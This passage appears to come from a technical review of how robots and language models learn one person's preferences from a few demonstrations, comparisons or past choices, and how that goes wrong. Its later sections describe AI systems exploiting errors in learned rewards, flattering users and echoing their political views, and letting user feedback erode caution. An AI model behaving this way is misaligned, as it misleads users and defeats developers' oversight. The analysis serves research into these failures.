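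The operator can demonstrate the task by steering the robot, rather than judging its runs. A demonstration is in effect a choice among all the runs the operator could have made, so it can be as informative as many comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues assume that the probability of a demonstration grows exponentially with its weighted sum. In three simulated tasks, the program learned as much from one demonstration followed by ten comparisons as from 20 to 35 comparisons alone. They also prove that, under their model, demonstrations should come first. The comparisons can then focus on what the demonstrations left uncertain.

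Those demonstrations came from a program that knew the true weights. In a study with real people, 15 participants used a keyboard to steer a robot arm towards a goal while keeping it low and away from an obstacle. Each trained the robot twice, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Bıyık and colleagues chose these amounts so that a simulated user would do about equally well with both. Participants clearly preferred the robot that had also learned from comparisons, and several said the arm was hard to control.

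The robots trained only on demonstrations often got the trade-off wrong. In several cases, the learned weight on avoiding the obstacle was too large, and the robot didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer to it in the test than in training. Comparisons were slow because the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or 11 minutes for all 15. Participants didn't rate this method as easier overall.

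One clumsy demonstration can mislead the delivery robot. Suppose an operator with a speed weight of 0.55 tries to demonstrate run D but accelerates too hard and produces run A. No weight makes A the best of the four runs. With the exponential model and the robot's existing scores, the weight that makes A most likely is about 0.79. The robot therefore chooses run C, which is even faster than A and uses more energy.

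People's demonstrations can also err consistently in one direction. Bıyık and colleagues cite a study suggesting that people want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do. Extra demonstrations would then make the system more confident in the wrong style. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, three demonstrations worked worse than one on the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce.

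### Written descriptions

An operator can use a description to add an objective the engineers never considered, or to state a firm requirement, such as finishing the shift on one battery charge, that a weighted sum may be unable to express. But people rarely write down how much of one objective they would give up for another. "Fast, but go easy on the battery" could describe run B or run D, although the two runs suit different weights.

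Many PRISM participants wrote instructions describing how they wanted a model to behave. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, responses based on these instructions beat ordinary responses 61.9% of the time. PReF's responses did so 76.7% of the time after five answers and 80.2% after ten. The comparison probably favours PReF, because a language model answered on the participants' behalf and a language model also judged the responses. The real participants in PRISM-X were no happier with a model that had received a description of them than with the standard one.

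Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ask the new user for no judgements. A language model reads a text profile of the user, which is either a written summary or examples of past activity, and writes many candidate responses. It also turns the question, the profile and each response into lists of numbers, which a small network uses to score the responses and pick one. The method is called factorised ranking because it separates understanding the text from scoring it; it doesn't divide the user's preferences into objectives.

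The small network learns from texts that earlier users wrote. For each text, the language model generates candidates, and a program scores each one by how much its sequence of words overlaps with the original's. On nine datasets, the network picked responses closer to the user's text than any of four general reward models did, although it has less than 0.4% of their parameters. When the task was to explain why a recommended item suits someone, it matched personalised reward models that had received labelled comparisons.

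This test rewards responses that resemble what the user would have written. That goal is sensible for drafting messages in someone's name but less suitable for answering questions, because people may want answers quite unlike anything they would write. Factorised ranking also produces no weights that the user could inspect or correct, and it can't learn a priority that never appears in the profile.

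### Past behaviour

Records of past decisions require no extra effort, and the decisions had real consequences for the person who made them. But those decisions depended on the options and circumstances at the time. An operator who always chose the slowest run last month may have had a failing battery. A system given only the operator's choices would infer a low weight on speed and keep driving slowly after the repair.

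It is also unclear what a system should do when people's behaviour conflicts with what they say. The school study treats the mismatch as a sign that parents don't know which attributes drive their choices. But if an easily noticed feature of a school swayed those choices, the parents' stated weights may be the better guide to what they want for their children. An agent fitted only to the choices would repeat the parents' mistake. Behaviour alone can't show which weights are the better guide, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann give. A system could show the person a few decisions where the two sets of weights favour different outcomes and ask which outcome they would endorse.

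### Getting more from the same answers

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PerSPL*, add responses that nobody has labelled to a user's few comparisons. These responses come from a shared pool with no record of who saw them, so they contain no information about the new user. After a first round of training on comparisons alone, the method repeats three steps:

1. For each user, the program fits a rising curve that converts a reward score into the probability that the user would have chosen such a response.
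2. It labels the responses in the pool that the curve places confidently on one side, and ignores the rest.
3. It trains a new reward model on the user's comparisons together with these automatic labels.

A response from the pool isn't paired with another, so the program has to judge it by its score alone, which scores learned from ordinary comparisons don't allow. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 101 and 100, and two responses to another score 1 and 0. Both rankings can be correct, but any threshold between 1 and 100 would mark the rejected response to the first prompt as good and the preferred response to the second as bad. PerSPL therefore adds a penalty that pushes the average score of each compared pair towards zero, so both pairs score about 0.5 and −0.5.

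PerSPL was the most accurate method on all four datasets that Xu and colleagues tested, but the pool helped new users little. With the penalty, adding the pool raised their accuracy by at most 0.6 points on HelpSteer2 and Reddit TLDR. Users from the main training gained 0.5 to 1.8 points. Without the penalty, the pool usually made predictions worse, in one case by 7 points for new users.

New users still had to supply between 9 and 50 comparisons. On one version of HelpSteer2, raising the number from 10 to 50 increased accuracy only from 65.5% to 66.0%. For Reddit TLDR, PerSPL describes a new user with a single number, the balance between two base functions. Fifty comparisons are probably enough to estimate that number well, so automatic labels would add little. Because these labels are derived from the user's own answers, they can repeat mistakes in those answers and can't reveal a preference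 the answers didn't show.

### What has to exist before the operator arrives

So few answers are enough only because someone prepared other material beforehand. Bıyık and colleagues needed no data from earlier operators, because engineers defined the objectives by hand. For driving, these were the car's position in its lane, its speed, its heading and its distance from other cars. If an operator cares about something else, such as a smooth ride, the answers can reveal that preference only as far as it overlaps with these four measures.

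PReF learns its objectives from data, so the data have to cover those objectives. For the test with volunteers, Shenfeld and colleagues used 84 simulated users who differed on seven attributes, such as whether they liked long or short responses. Each user cared about two of the seven and gave 100 answers. Several people should also judge the same pairs, because otherwise a difference between two people's answers may come from the questions rather than their preferences. PRISM contains almost no such overlap, so Shenfeld and colleagues had a language model add 50 simulated judgements per prompt. Cai and colleagues trained on PRISM without this addition, so overlap isn't strictly necessary, but they gained less than one point from personalisation.

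The table separates what the new operator provides from what others provided earlier.

| Study | Signal from the new operator | Amount | Prepared earlier, and by whom | Who answered as the new operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (Meta-MORL) | Exact weights | One set | For the humanoid, 690 training rounds with 30 sets of weights each, from a program | Program |
| Ren and colleagues (ANOLE) | Comparisons | 10 | True rewards of earlier tasks, from a program | Program; people in three tasks |
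| Hejna and Sadigh | Comparisons | 200–2,500 from a program, 36–100 from people | 1.5 million comparisons, from a program (Meta-World) | Program; people in four tasks |
| Bıyık and colleagues | Demonstration and comparisons | 1 and 15 | Objectives defined by engineers; no earlier operators | People |
| Shenfeld and colleagues (PReF) | Comparisons | 15 | Up to 8,400 choices, from a language model | People |
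| Singh and colleagues (FSPO) | Comparisons | 8 in simulation, 9 from people | 1.378 million examples, from language models | Language model; people |
| Cai and colleagues | Recorded choices | About 3 dialogues (PRISM) or 50 pairs (Reddit TLDR) | Choices of about 640 people (PRISM), or 100–150 pairs from each of 20 people (Reddit TLDR) | People |
| Xu and colleagues (PerSPL) | Comparisons | 9–50 | 475–4,500 comparisons from people or simulated users, plus 3,166–149,632 unlabelled items | People in two datasets, programs in two |
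| Ma and colleagues (factorised ranking) | Text profile | No comparisons | Texts written by earlier users, with candidates scored by a program | Nobody; people's own texts served as the standard |

The amounts in the third column depend heavily on how much the system still has to learn. Bıyık and colleagues used 15 comparisons and one demonstration to determine only three weights for the robot arm, whereas Hejna and Sadigh's robot also had to learn from comparisons what the task was.

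## How few examples mislead, and what limits the harm

An operator who answers 15 questions will probably get some wrong, and the pairs the program shows may leave out something the operator cares about. The system then acts on the wrong trade-off, often with no visible sign of trouble.

### When the prior outweighs the person

Suppose 19 in 20 delivery operators put speed first and one in 20 puts the battery first. The system has correctly learned these proportions from earlier operators. Every operator gets 20% of answers wrong, so on a question that the two groups would answer differently, operators in the battery group give the battery answer 80% of the time and those in the speed group give it 20% of the time. Each battery answer therefore multiplies the odds that an operator belongs to the battery group by four.

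| Battery answers so far | Odds of the unusual trade-off | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |
| 4 | 256 to 19 | 93% |

The system still drives for speed after two correct answers from a battery operator. Each wrong answer cancels a correct one, and the system changes its behaviour only once battery answers outnumber speed answers by three. Only 51% of battery operators would answer all of the first three questions correctly. The system needs nine questions to recognise 91% of them, counting only questions on which the two groups differ.

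The system uses its information correctly. With three answers, it misjudges 3.2% of all operators, while a system that ignored the prior and followed the majority of the answers would misjudge 10.4%. But the prior concentrates the errors on the few battery operators. The system gives the wrong trade-off to 49% of them and to fewer than 1% of speed operators.

Meta-learned systems rarely store explicit odds. Their starting point acts as a prior instead, and the size and number of training steps determine how far a person's answers can move the system away from it. The evidence that this harms people is only suggestive. Predictions for some PRISM participants were worse than guessing, though chance may explain much of that, and Hejna and Sadigh suspected that the prior hurt their robot's performance on the Door Close task.

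One remedy is to give badly fitted users more weight during meta-training. When Cai and colleagues tested this on PRISM, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new users rose from 37.2% to 37.9%, which is less than the typical variation between random splits of the users. Asking more questions should help more if the questions distinguish the unusual trade-off from the common one, because each answer reduces the influence of the prior.

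### When the answers fit the wrong feature

Suppose a user picks the longer of two responses three times because the longer ones contain worked examples. These choices fit both a preference for worked examples and a preference for length. If the system infers a preference for length, it will pad its answers. Researchers call this error causal confusion, meaning that the learned reward depends on a feature that accompanies the user's choices but isn't the reason for them.

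With few answers, at least one irrelevant difference between responses is almost certain to match every choice by chance. Suppose pairs of responses differ in 100 irrelevant and independent ways, each equally likely to favour either response. After five answers, about three of the 100 will match every choice on average, and the chance that at least one does is 96%. After ten answers, that chance falls to 9%.

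A method that adapts only two weights can't fit many coincidental patterns in the examples, which is a good reason to use base reward functions. But the base functions can already mix up two objectives before adaptation begins. If longer responses were also clearer throughout the earlier data, one base function may reward length and clarity together, and no set of weights can then separate them.

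Even a large dataset doesn't guarantee a correct reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for three simulated robot arms on 52,326 comparisons each. A program labelled the comparisons using the true reward. The reward models predicted new comparisons well, but robots trained with these models often failed.

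| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, most recorded runs brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to give a higher reward for a smaller signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions, instead of a smaller distance. In front of the face, reducing one also reduces the other. Past the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head.

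Simulated human errors made the robots behave much worse, even though the reward models stayed accurate on new comparisons. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%. When Tien and colleagues removed information about the food from the reward model's inputs, success at feeding fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth without keeping the food on it. A robot trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without that information. A delivery operator who prefers slow runs because the parcels are fragile could similarly mislead a robot that has no information about what it is carrying.

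*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the effect of misleading cues. A simulated robot arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. In each task, the larger cube always had the same colour during training, and the test swapped the colours. The table shows how often image-based reward models chose correctly when the task was to pick up the cube.

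| Training | Usual colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| One task, comparisons only | 83% | 17% |
| Four tasks, comparisons only | 87% | 53% |
| Four tasks, comparisons with reasons | 98% | 96% |

The larger cube was red in two of the four tasks and blue in the others, so colour alone could not explain all the choices. This is encouraging for meta-learning, because earlier tasks that vary in irrelevant details can rule out a false connection before the new operator arrives.

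The reasons helped even more. Each one was a short sentence, such as "the cube is larger", which a language model turned into a vector $\psi$. Hwang and colleagues split the vector $\phi$ that represents a run into two parts:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

In the version shown in the table, training makes the part along the reason account for the choice and pushes the two runs towards equal scores on the rest, so colour can no longer explain why one run was chosen.

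With exact positions instead of images, training on one task gave 98% accuracy with the usual colours and 54% with swapped colours. Training on two tasks with reasons raised accuracy with swapped colours to 82%, or to 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason. An operator might need to explain only a few of their choices. But these experiments used 1,000 comparisons per task, and a program supplied reasons that were always correct. People may give a plausible reason that isn't what decided their choice.

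Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* why more data of the same kind doesn't stop irrelevant cues from gaining weight. Such a cue can gain weight because it predicts the winner directly, or because it tends to occur together with a quality that does matter. Both effects depend on the source of the comparisons, so a larger sample from the same source has the same fault.

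Their remedy is to add ties, which are pairs with the same substance but a different cue, such as one answer at two lengths. The program names either response the winner, with equal probability. If the model gives one response a lead of $m$, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} + \log\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}\right]$$

This is lowest when $m$ is zero, so training removes any reward that comes from the cue alone. Training on a pair that the model already scores equally has no effect. Moya and colleagues therefore pick the ties with the largest lead or the largest predicted effect. In tests that included large language models, this method needed fewer ties than random selection to reduce reliance on the cue by a similar amount.

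Making a cue random during training can also reduce a model's reliance on it. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) trained models to score image quality from inputs that also contained cues, such as a numerical hint or a longer text. Models that had learned to rely on a cue did worse than control models once the cue pointed the wrong way. When the cues were random in training, the models largely stopped responding to them.

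Both remedies require someone to decide that a cue is irrelevant. That is harder when the aim is to learn one person's taste, because some people do want short answers. A developer who removed the effect of length from the reward for everyone would take that choice away from them. The system could instead show the user the same content at two lengths. If the user has no preference between them, they probably made their earlier choices for some other reason.

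### How optimisation enlarges an error

A learned reward is the person's true reward plus an error. Training searches for behaviour with a high learned reward, whether that comes from real quality or a large positive error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that a reward model can therefore be accurate on average and still lead to bad behaviour, because optimisation concentrates on behaviour that the model scores too highly.

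Suppose a program generates 16 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. True quality and the model's errors each have a standard deviation of 1, and the errors are independent. The winning response will appear to be about 2.5 points above average, and half of that will be error. If the reward model has seen fewer answers and its errors are twice as large, the apparent gain rises to 3.9 points while the real gain falls to 0.8.

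In this example the search still helps. Optimisation does real damage when the errors grow as behaviour moves away from the examples, as happened with the spoon. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Their formula for reinforcement learning is

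$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved from its original behaviour, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. At 2.7 times that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the model is worse than before training. Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they found no explicit law for its effect. Their formula therefore can't tell a developer how far it is safe to optimise a reward fitted to ten answers.

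Methods without a separate reward model, such as FSPO, can also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits them. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, and that correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, studied the problem with personal rewards. A language model with access to a user's past texts wrote up to 30 candidates for a headline, title, abstract, review or post, and a reward model picked one. Zhang and He measured quality by how closely the words matched what the user had actually written. They derive an approximate formula for the quality of the pick from $N$ candidates:

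$$U(N) \approx \mu + \rho\,\sigma\,c\,\sqrt{\ln N}$$

The candidates have average quality $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, $c$ is a constant, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true quality. Each extra candidate improves the expected result if $\rho$ is positive and worsens it if $\rho$ is negative.

Separate reward models for each user were unreliable. For product reviews, the correlation was below 0.1 for a quarter of users, so the model gave them almost no help in choosing. No user had this problem with a single shared model. For academic titles, the correlation was negative on 37% of requests with the personal models and on 46% with the shared one. Zhang and He call this reward hacking, but a model that scored at random would also have a negative correlation about half the time, so the 46% looks more like a failure to learn users' preferences than exploitation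 of the reward model.

Over all five tasks, the personal models had an effective correlation of 0.19, no better than the shared model's 0.20. Zhang and He raised it to 0.61 by having each personal model predict its own uncertainty as well as the score. For an example with true score $y$, predicted score $\mu$ and predicted variance $\sigma^2$ (here for a single prediction), the main part of the loss is

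$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

A high variance reduces the penalty for getting an unpredictable example wrong, so that example influences the predicted scores less. The share of users with almost useless predictions fell from 15% to zero, and the share of requests with a negative correlation fell from 25% to 6%.

These users had the longest histories in the datasets, and Zhang and He say they did not study people with little data. So ordinary personal reward models failed even with ample data. Models fitted to a handful of answers would probably do worse, though a method that adapts only two weights has fewer ways to go wrong.

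*PIRA* (2025) describes two other kinds of remedy. One keeps the trained model close to behaviour that people have already judged, which limits the damage but also the improvement. The other combines several reward models or penalises uncertain scores, and is often complicated to apply. The first kind can also fail. When Tien and colleagues penalised their robots for leaving the training data, the robots learned to exploit the penalty too, and performed even worse.

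### When safety becomes negotiable

In a weighted sum, any objective can be traded off against the others. If one of the base functions measures caution, a user's choices can lower its weight even when none of those choices involved danger.

Suppose a reward gives helpfulness and caution weights of 0.5 each. A user prefers a direct answer that scores 2 points higher on helpfulness and 1 point lower on caution, because it leaves out a tedious disclaimer. With the gradient step from the section on recorded choices and a step size of 0.1, ten such choices in one batch move the weights to about 1.26 and 0.12. One point of helpfulness now makes up for about ten points of caution, instead of one. With 14 such choices in the batch, the weight on caution would be slightly negative, so the reward would favour reckless answers. The user only wanted fewer disclaimers, but the new weights also apply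 to questions about mixing household chemicals.

LoRe keeps the weights non-negative, which prevents the reversal but still lets the weight on caution fall to zero. Cai and colleagues' very small steps would leave that weight almost unchanged, but a developer who wanted faster adaptation would have to give up that protection. The two base functions in Cai and colleagues' method are also unnamed, and caution may be spread over both, so nobody could track it by watching a single weight.

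Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly enforce safety limits, and they did not test it on dangerous requests. The arithmetic shows that users' choices could weaken an assistant's caution, but the size of this effect with real users is unknown.

### Flattery and confirmation

People often enjoy agreement and praise, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favour both. In the controlled comparison of PRISM-X, even the model trained on everyone's ratings together flattered participants more than the standard model did, so flattery doesn't require personalisation. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering, and said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

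OpenAI's signal came from users in general, and the personalised model in PRISM-X had about 45 ratings per person, so neither case involved fitting a model to a handful of answers. The same mechanism would operate with fewer answers, and personalisation adds another risk, because the model can learn to repeat each user's own opinions.

Suppose that 70% of the time, a user prefers an answer that supports their political view to one that challenges it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the supporting answer scores $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85 points, higher. An assistant that always gives the highest-scoring answer will give the supporting one every time, even though the user prefers the other 30% of the time.

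Training with a penalty for moving away from the original model softens this only if the penalty is strong. Let the original model give both answers equally often. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives the supporting answer with odds of

$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At $\beta = 1$ the assistant reproduces the user's 70%. At $\beta = 0.1$, a value that Singh and colleagues tried in FSPO with a different loss, the odds against a challenging answer are about 4,800 to 1. The user then sees almost no challenging answers to choose from, so later choices can't correct the assistant.

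Cai and colleagues warn that personal rewards could reinforce biases and amplify extreme preferences. They suggest keeping each user's reward closer to other people's or requiring some variety in the answers, but they tested neither. Requiring variety means the assistant would sometimes give an answer that it predicts the user will like less. Flattery is harder to fix from the user's choices alone, because they don't show whether the user wants praise or is susceptible to it.

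### Asking again when plausible weights disagree

A system can keep several sets of weights that fit the answers, work out the best behaviour under each, and ask another question only if those behaviours differ. For example, the answers in the section on theory fit weights on speed, energy and clearance of either (0.58, 0.42, 0) or (0.058, 0.042, 0.9), but only the first set ranks the close-cutting run E above D.

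The robot should therefore ask the operator to compare D and E before it drives E near people. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first kind of operator would pick E 83% of the time and the second 3% of the time. If the two were equally likely beforehand, a choice of E would make the odds 27 to 1 in favour of the first, and a choice of D almost 6 to 1 in favour of the second. The question takes the operator several seconds to answer and could prevent a serious mistake.

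The experimental evidence is mixed. Hejna and Sadigh chose questions on which copies of a reward model disagreed, but this helped only on some tasks. Such disagreements may not affect what the robot should do. Questions about runs whose value was in dispute, as in OPRIDE, worked better. Both studies tested how efficiently a robot learned, so they don't show how many harmful actions the extra questions prevented.

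Copies of a reward model can also agree and still be wrong. If colour and size always went together in the examples, every copy may have learned colour when the preference was for size. The set of candidates has to include the explanation that nobody has considered, which is difficult. Uncertainty estimates may not help when selecting answers either. Zhang and He found that their predicted variance improved training but gave no further benefit when they also used it for selection.

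### Falling back on the general model

Until a person has given enough answers, the system could use a model trained on everybody's data, because adapting to one person from very few examples can do worse than not adapting. This happened with P-GenRM given one or two earlier choices, FSPO given up to four, and Li and colleagues' corrections given two to four.

A gradual version mixes the two rewards:

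$$r = (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{general}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{personal}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n+k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers and $k$ controls how quickly the weight on the personal reward grows with $n$. With $k = 10$, the personal reward gets 23% of the weight after three answers and 75% after 30. Developers can choose $k$ without asking extra questions by treating earlier users as if they were new and checking which value best predicts their remaining choices.

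This safeguard most disadvantages people whose wishes differ most from the average, because they wait longest for the system to adapt. For the battery operator at the start of this section, falling back leaves the original problem unsolved. A fair system would at least let such a person state the unusual priority directly.

The general model also has to be good enough to fall back on. In Zhang and He's tests, the shared reward model beat the personal ones on product reviews but did no better than random selection on academic titles. Developers should remove the personal history from the input when they fall back, because including it usually made the general reward models in Ma and colleagues' tests less accurate.

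### Testing on answers held back

The system could fit the weights to some of a person's answers and check them against the others, but with so few answers the check is weak. If the system holds back five of ten answers, it has only five to learn from. A model that guesses at random still has a 19% chance of getting at least four of the five held-back answers right, and a model that is right 80% of the time has a 26% chance of getting no more than three. The system can use more of the answers for each fit by leaving out one at a time and refitting to the rest, which takes little compute when there are only a few weights.

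A larger test set would remove the effect of chance but not the more serious problem, which is that the held-back answers usually concern the same kinds of options as the answers used to fit the model. Tien and colleagues' reward models scored 93% to 98% on such a test and still produced robots that failed. In Ma and colleagues' comparison, which covered only six reward models, accuracy on recorded choices also barely predicted the quality of answers.

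Testing what the system does after optimisation would be more informative. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the failing robot 45 points on average and a successful one 3. One comparison between these two behaviours would have exposed the error, because a person can see that an arm spinning on the spot isn't reaching for anything. An operator could likewise compare a run from the adapted robot with one from the general model. This requires training the robot first and, when mistakes could hurt someone, showing the result in a simulator.

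Developers can also test whether an agent relies on a suspected cue, as Hwang and colleagues did by swapping the colours. For a language model, developers could shorten the preferred response without changing its content and see whether its score falls. These tests find only the errors that developers think to look for.

### Showing the operator the weights

An operator who sees that the robot has put 79% of the weight on speed may notice the mistake immediately. People know their own priorities moderately well, according to the studies in the previous section, so they should catch large errors more reliably than small ones. Correcting a weight by hand also takes less time than answering several more questions.

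Inspection has already helped researchers find mistakes. Tien and colleagues plotted how the learned reward responded to each input and saw that it rose as the arm moved away from the target in one direction. But they knew the correct reward. Researchers still need to test whether ordinary operators would notice a wrong weight or just accept a plausible number.

Many systems have nothing that a user can read. Users can't interpret a weight on one of Cai and colleagues' unnamed base functions. P-GenRM's written criteria, with points for qualities such as creativity, are much easier to check. The robot could state what a weight implies, such as "I will arrive four minutes later to save a tenth of the battery", instead of showing a bare number, and let the operator object. However, a language model's written explanation may not describe what actually determines the scores.

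### Limits outside the adjustable weights

Some requirements should not depend on anyone's answers. The system can rule out unacceptable options first and apply the personal reward only to those that remain:

$$\max_y\; r_w(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x, y) \le L$$

Here $c$ measures the harm a response or behaviour $y$ could do in situation $x$, and $L$ is the limit. The weights $w$ don't appear in the condition, so no answer from the operator can relax it. If the delivery robot must score at least 3 on clearance, it never drives run E, whatever it infers about the operator.

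Cai and colleagues suggest two ways to do something similar for language models but tested neither. Developers could add shared safety constraints during meta-training, or use a separate safety model to filter the responses. Only the filter is fully outside the personal weights, because constraints in meta-training shape the starting point, and later adaptation could move away from it.

A fixed limit can rule out a better option when it doesn't suit the situation. In an empty warehouse, run E would be faster than D without endangering anyone, but the robot would still have to avoid it. Someone also has to choose the limit, and an operator who disagrees can't adjust it through feedback. This loss of control is deliberate for dangerous behaviour, but would be hard to justify for matters of taste.

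The measure of harm can also be wrong, and optimisation will exploit its errors just as it exploits errors in the reward. Suppose a filter misses 1% of unsafe responses. If the language model generates 100 unsafe candidates and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. When unsafe candidates score highest on the personal reward, the system will choose one that got through. A filter that looks reliable on single responses therefore also needs testing against the search the deployed system will run.
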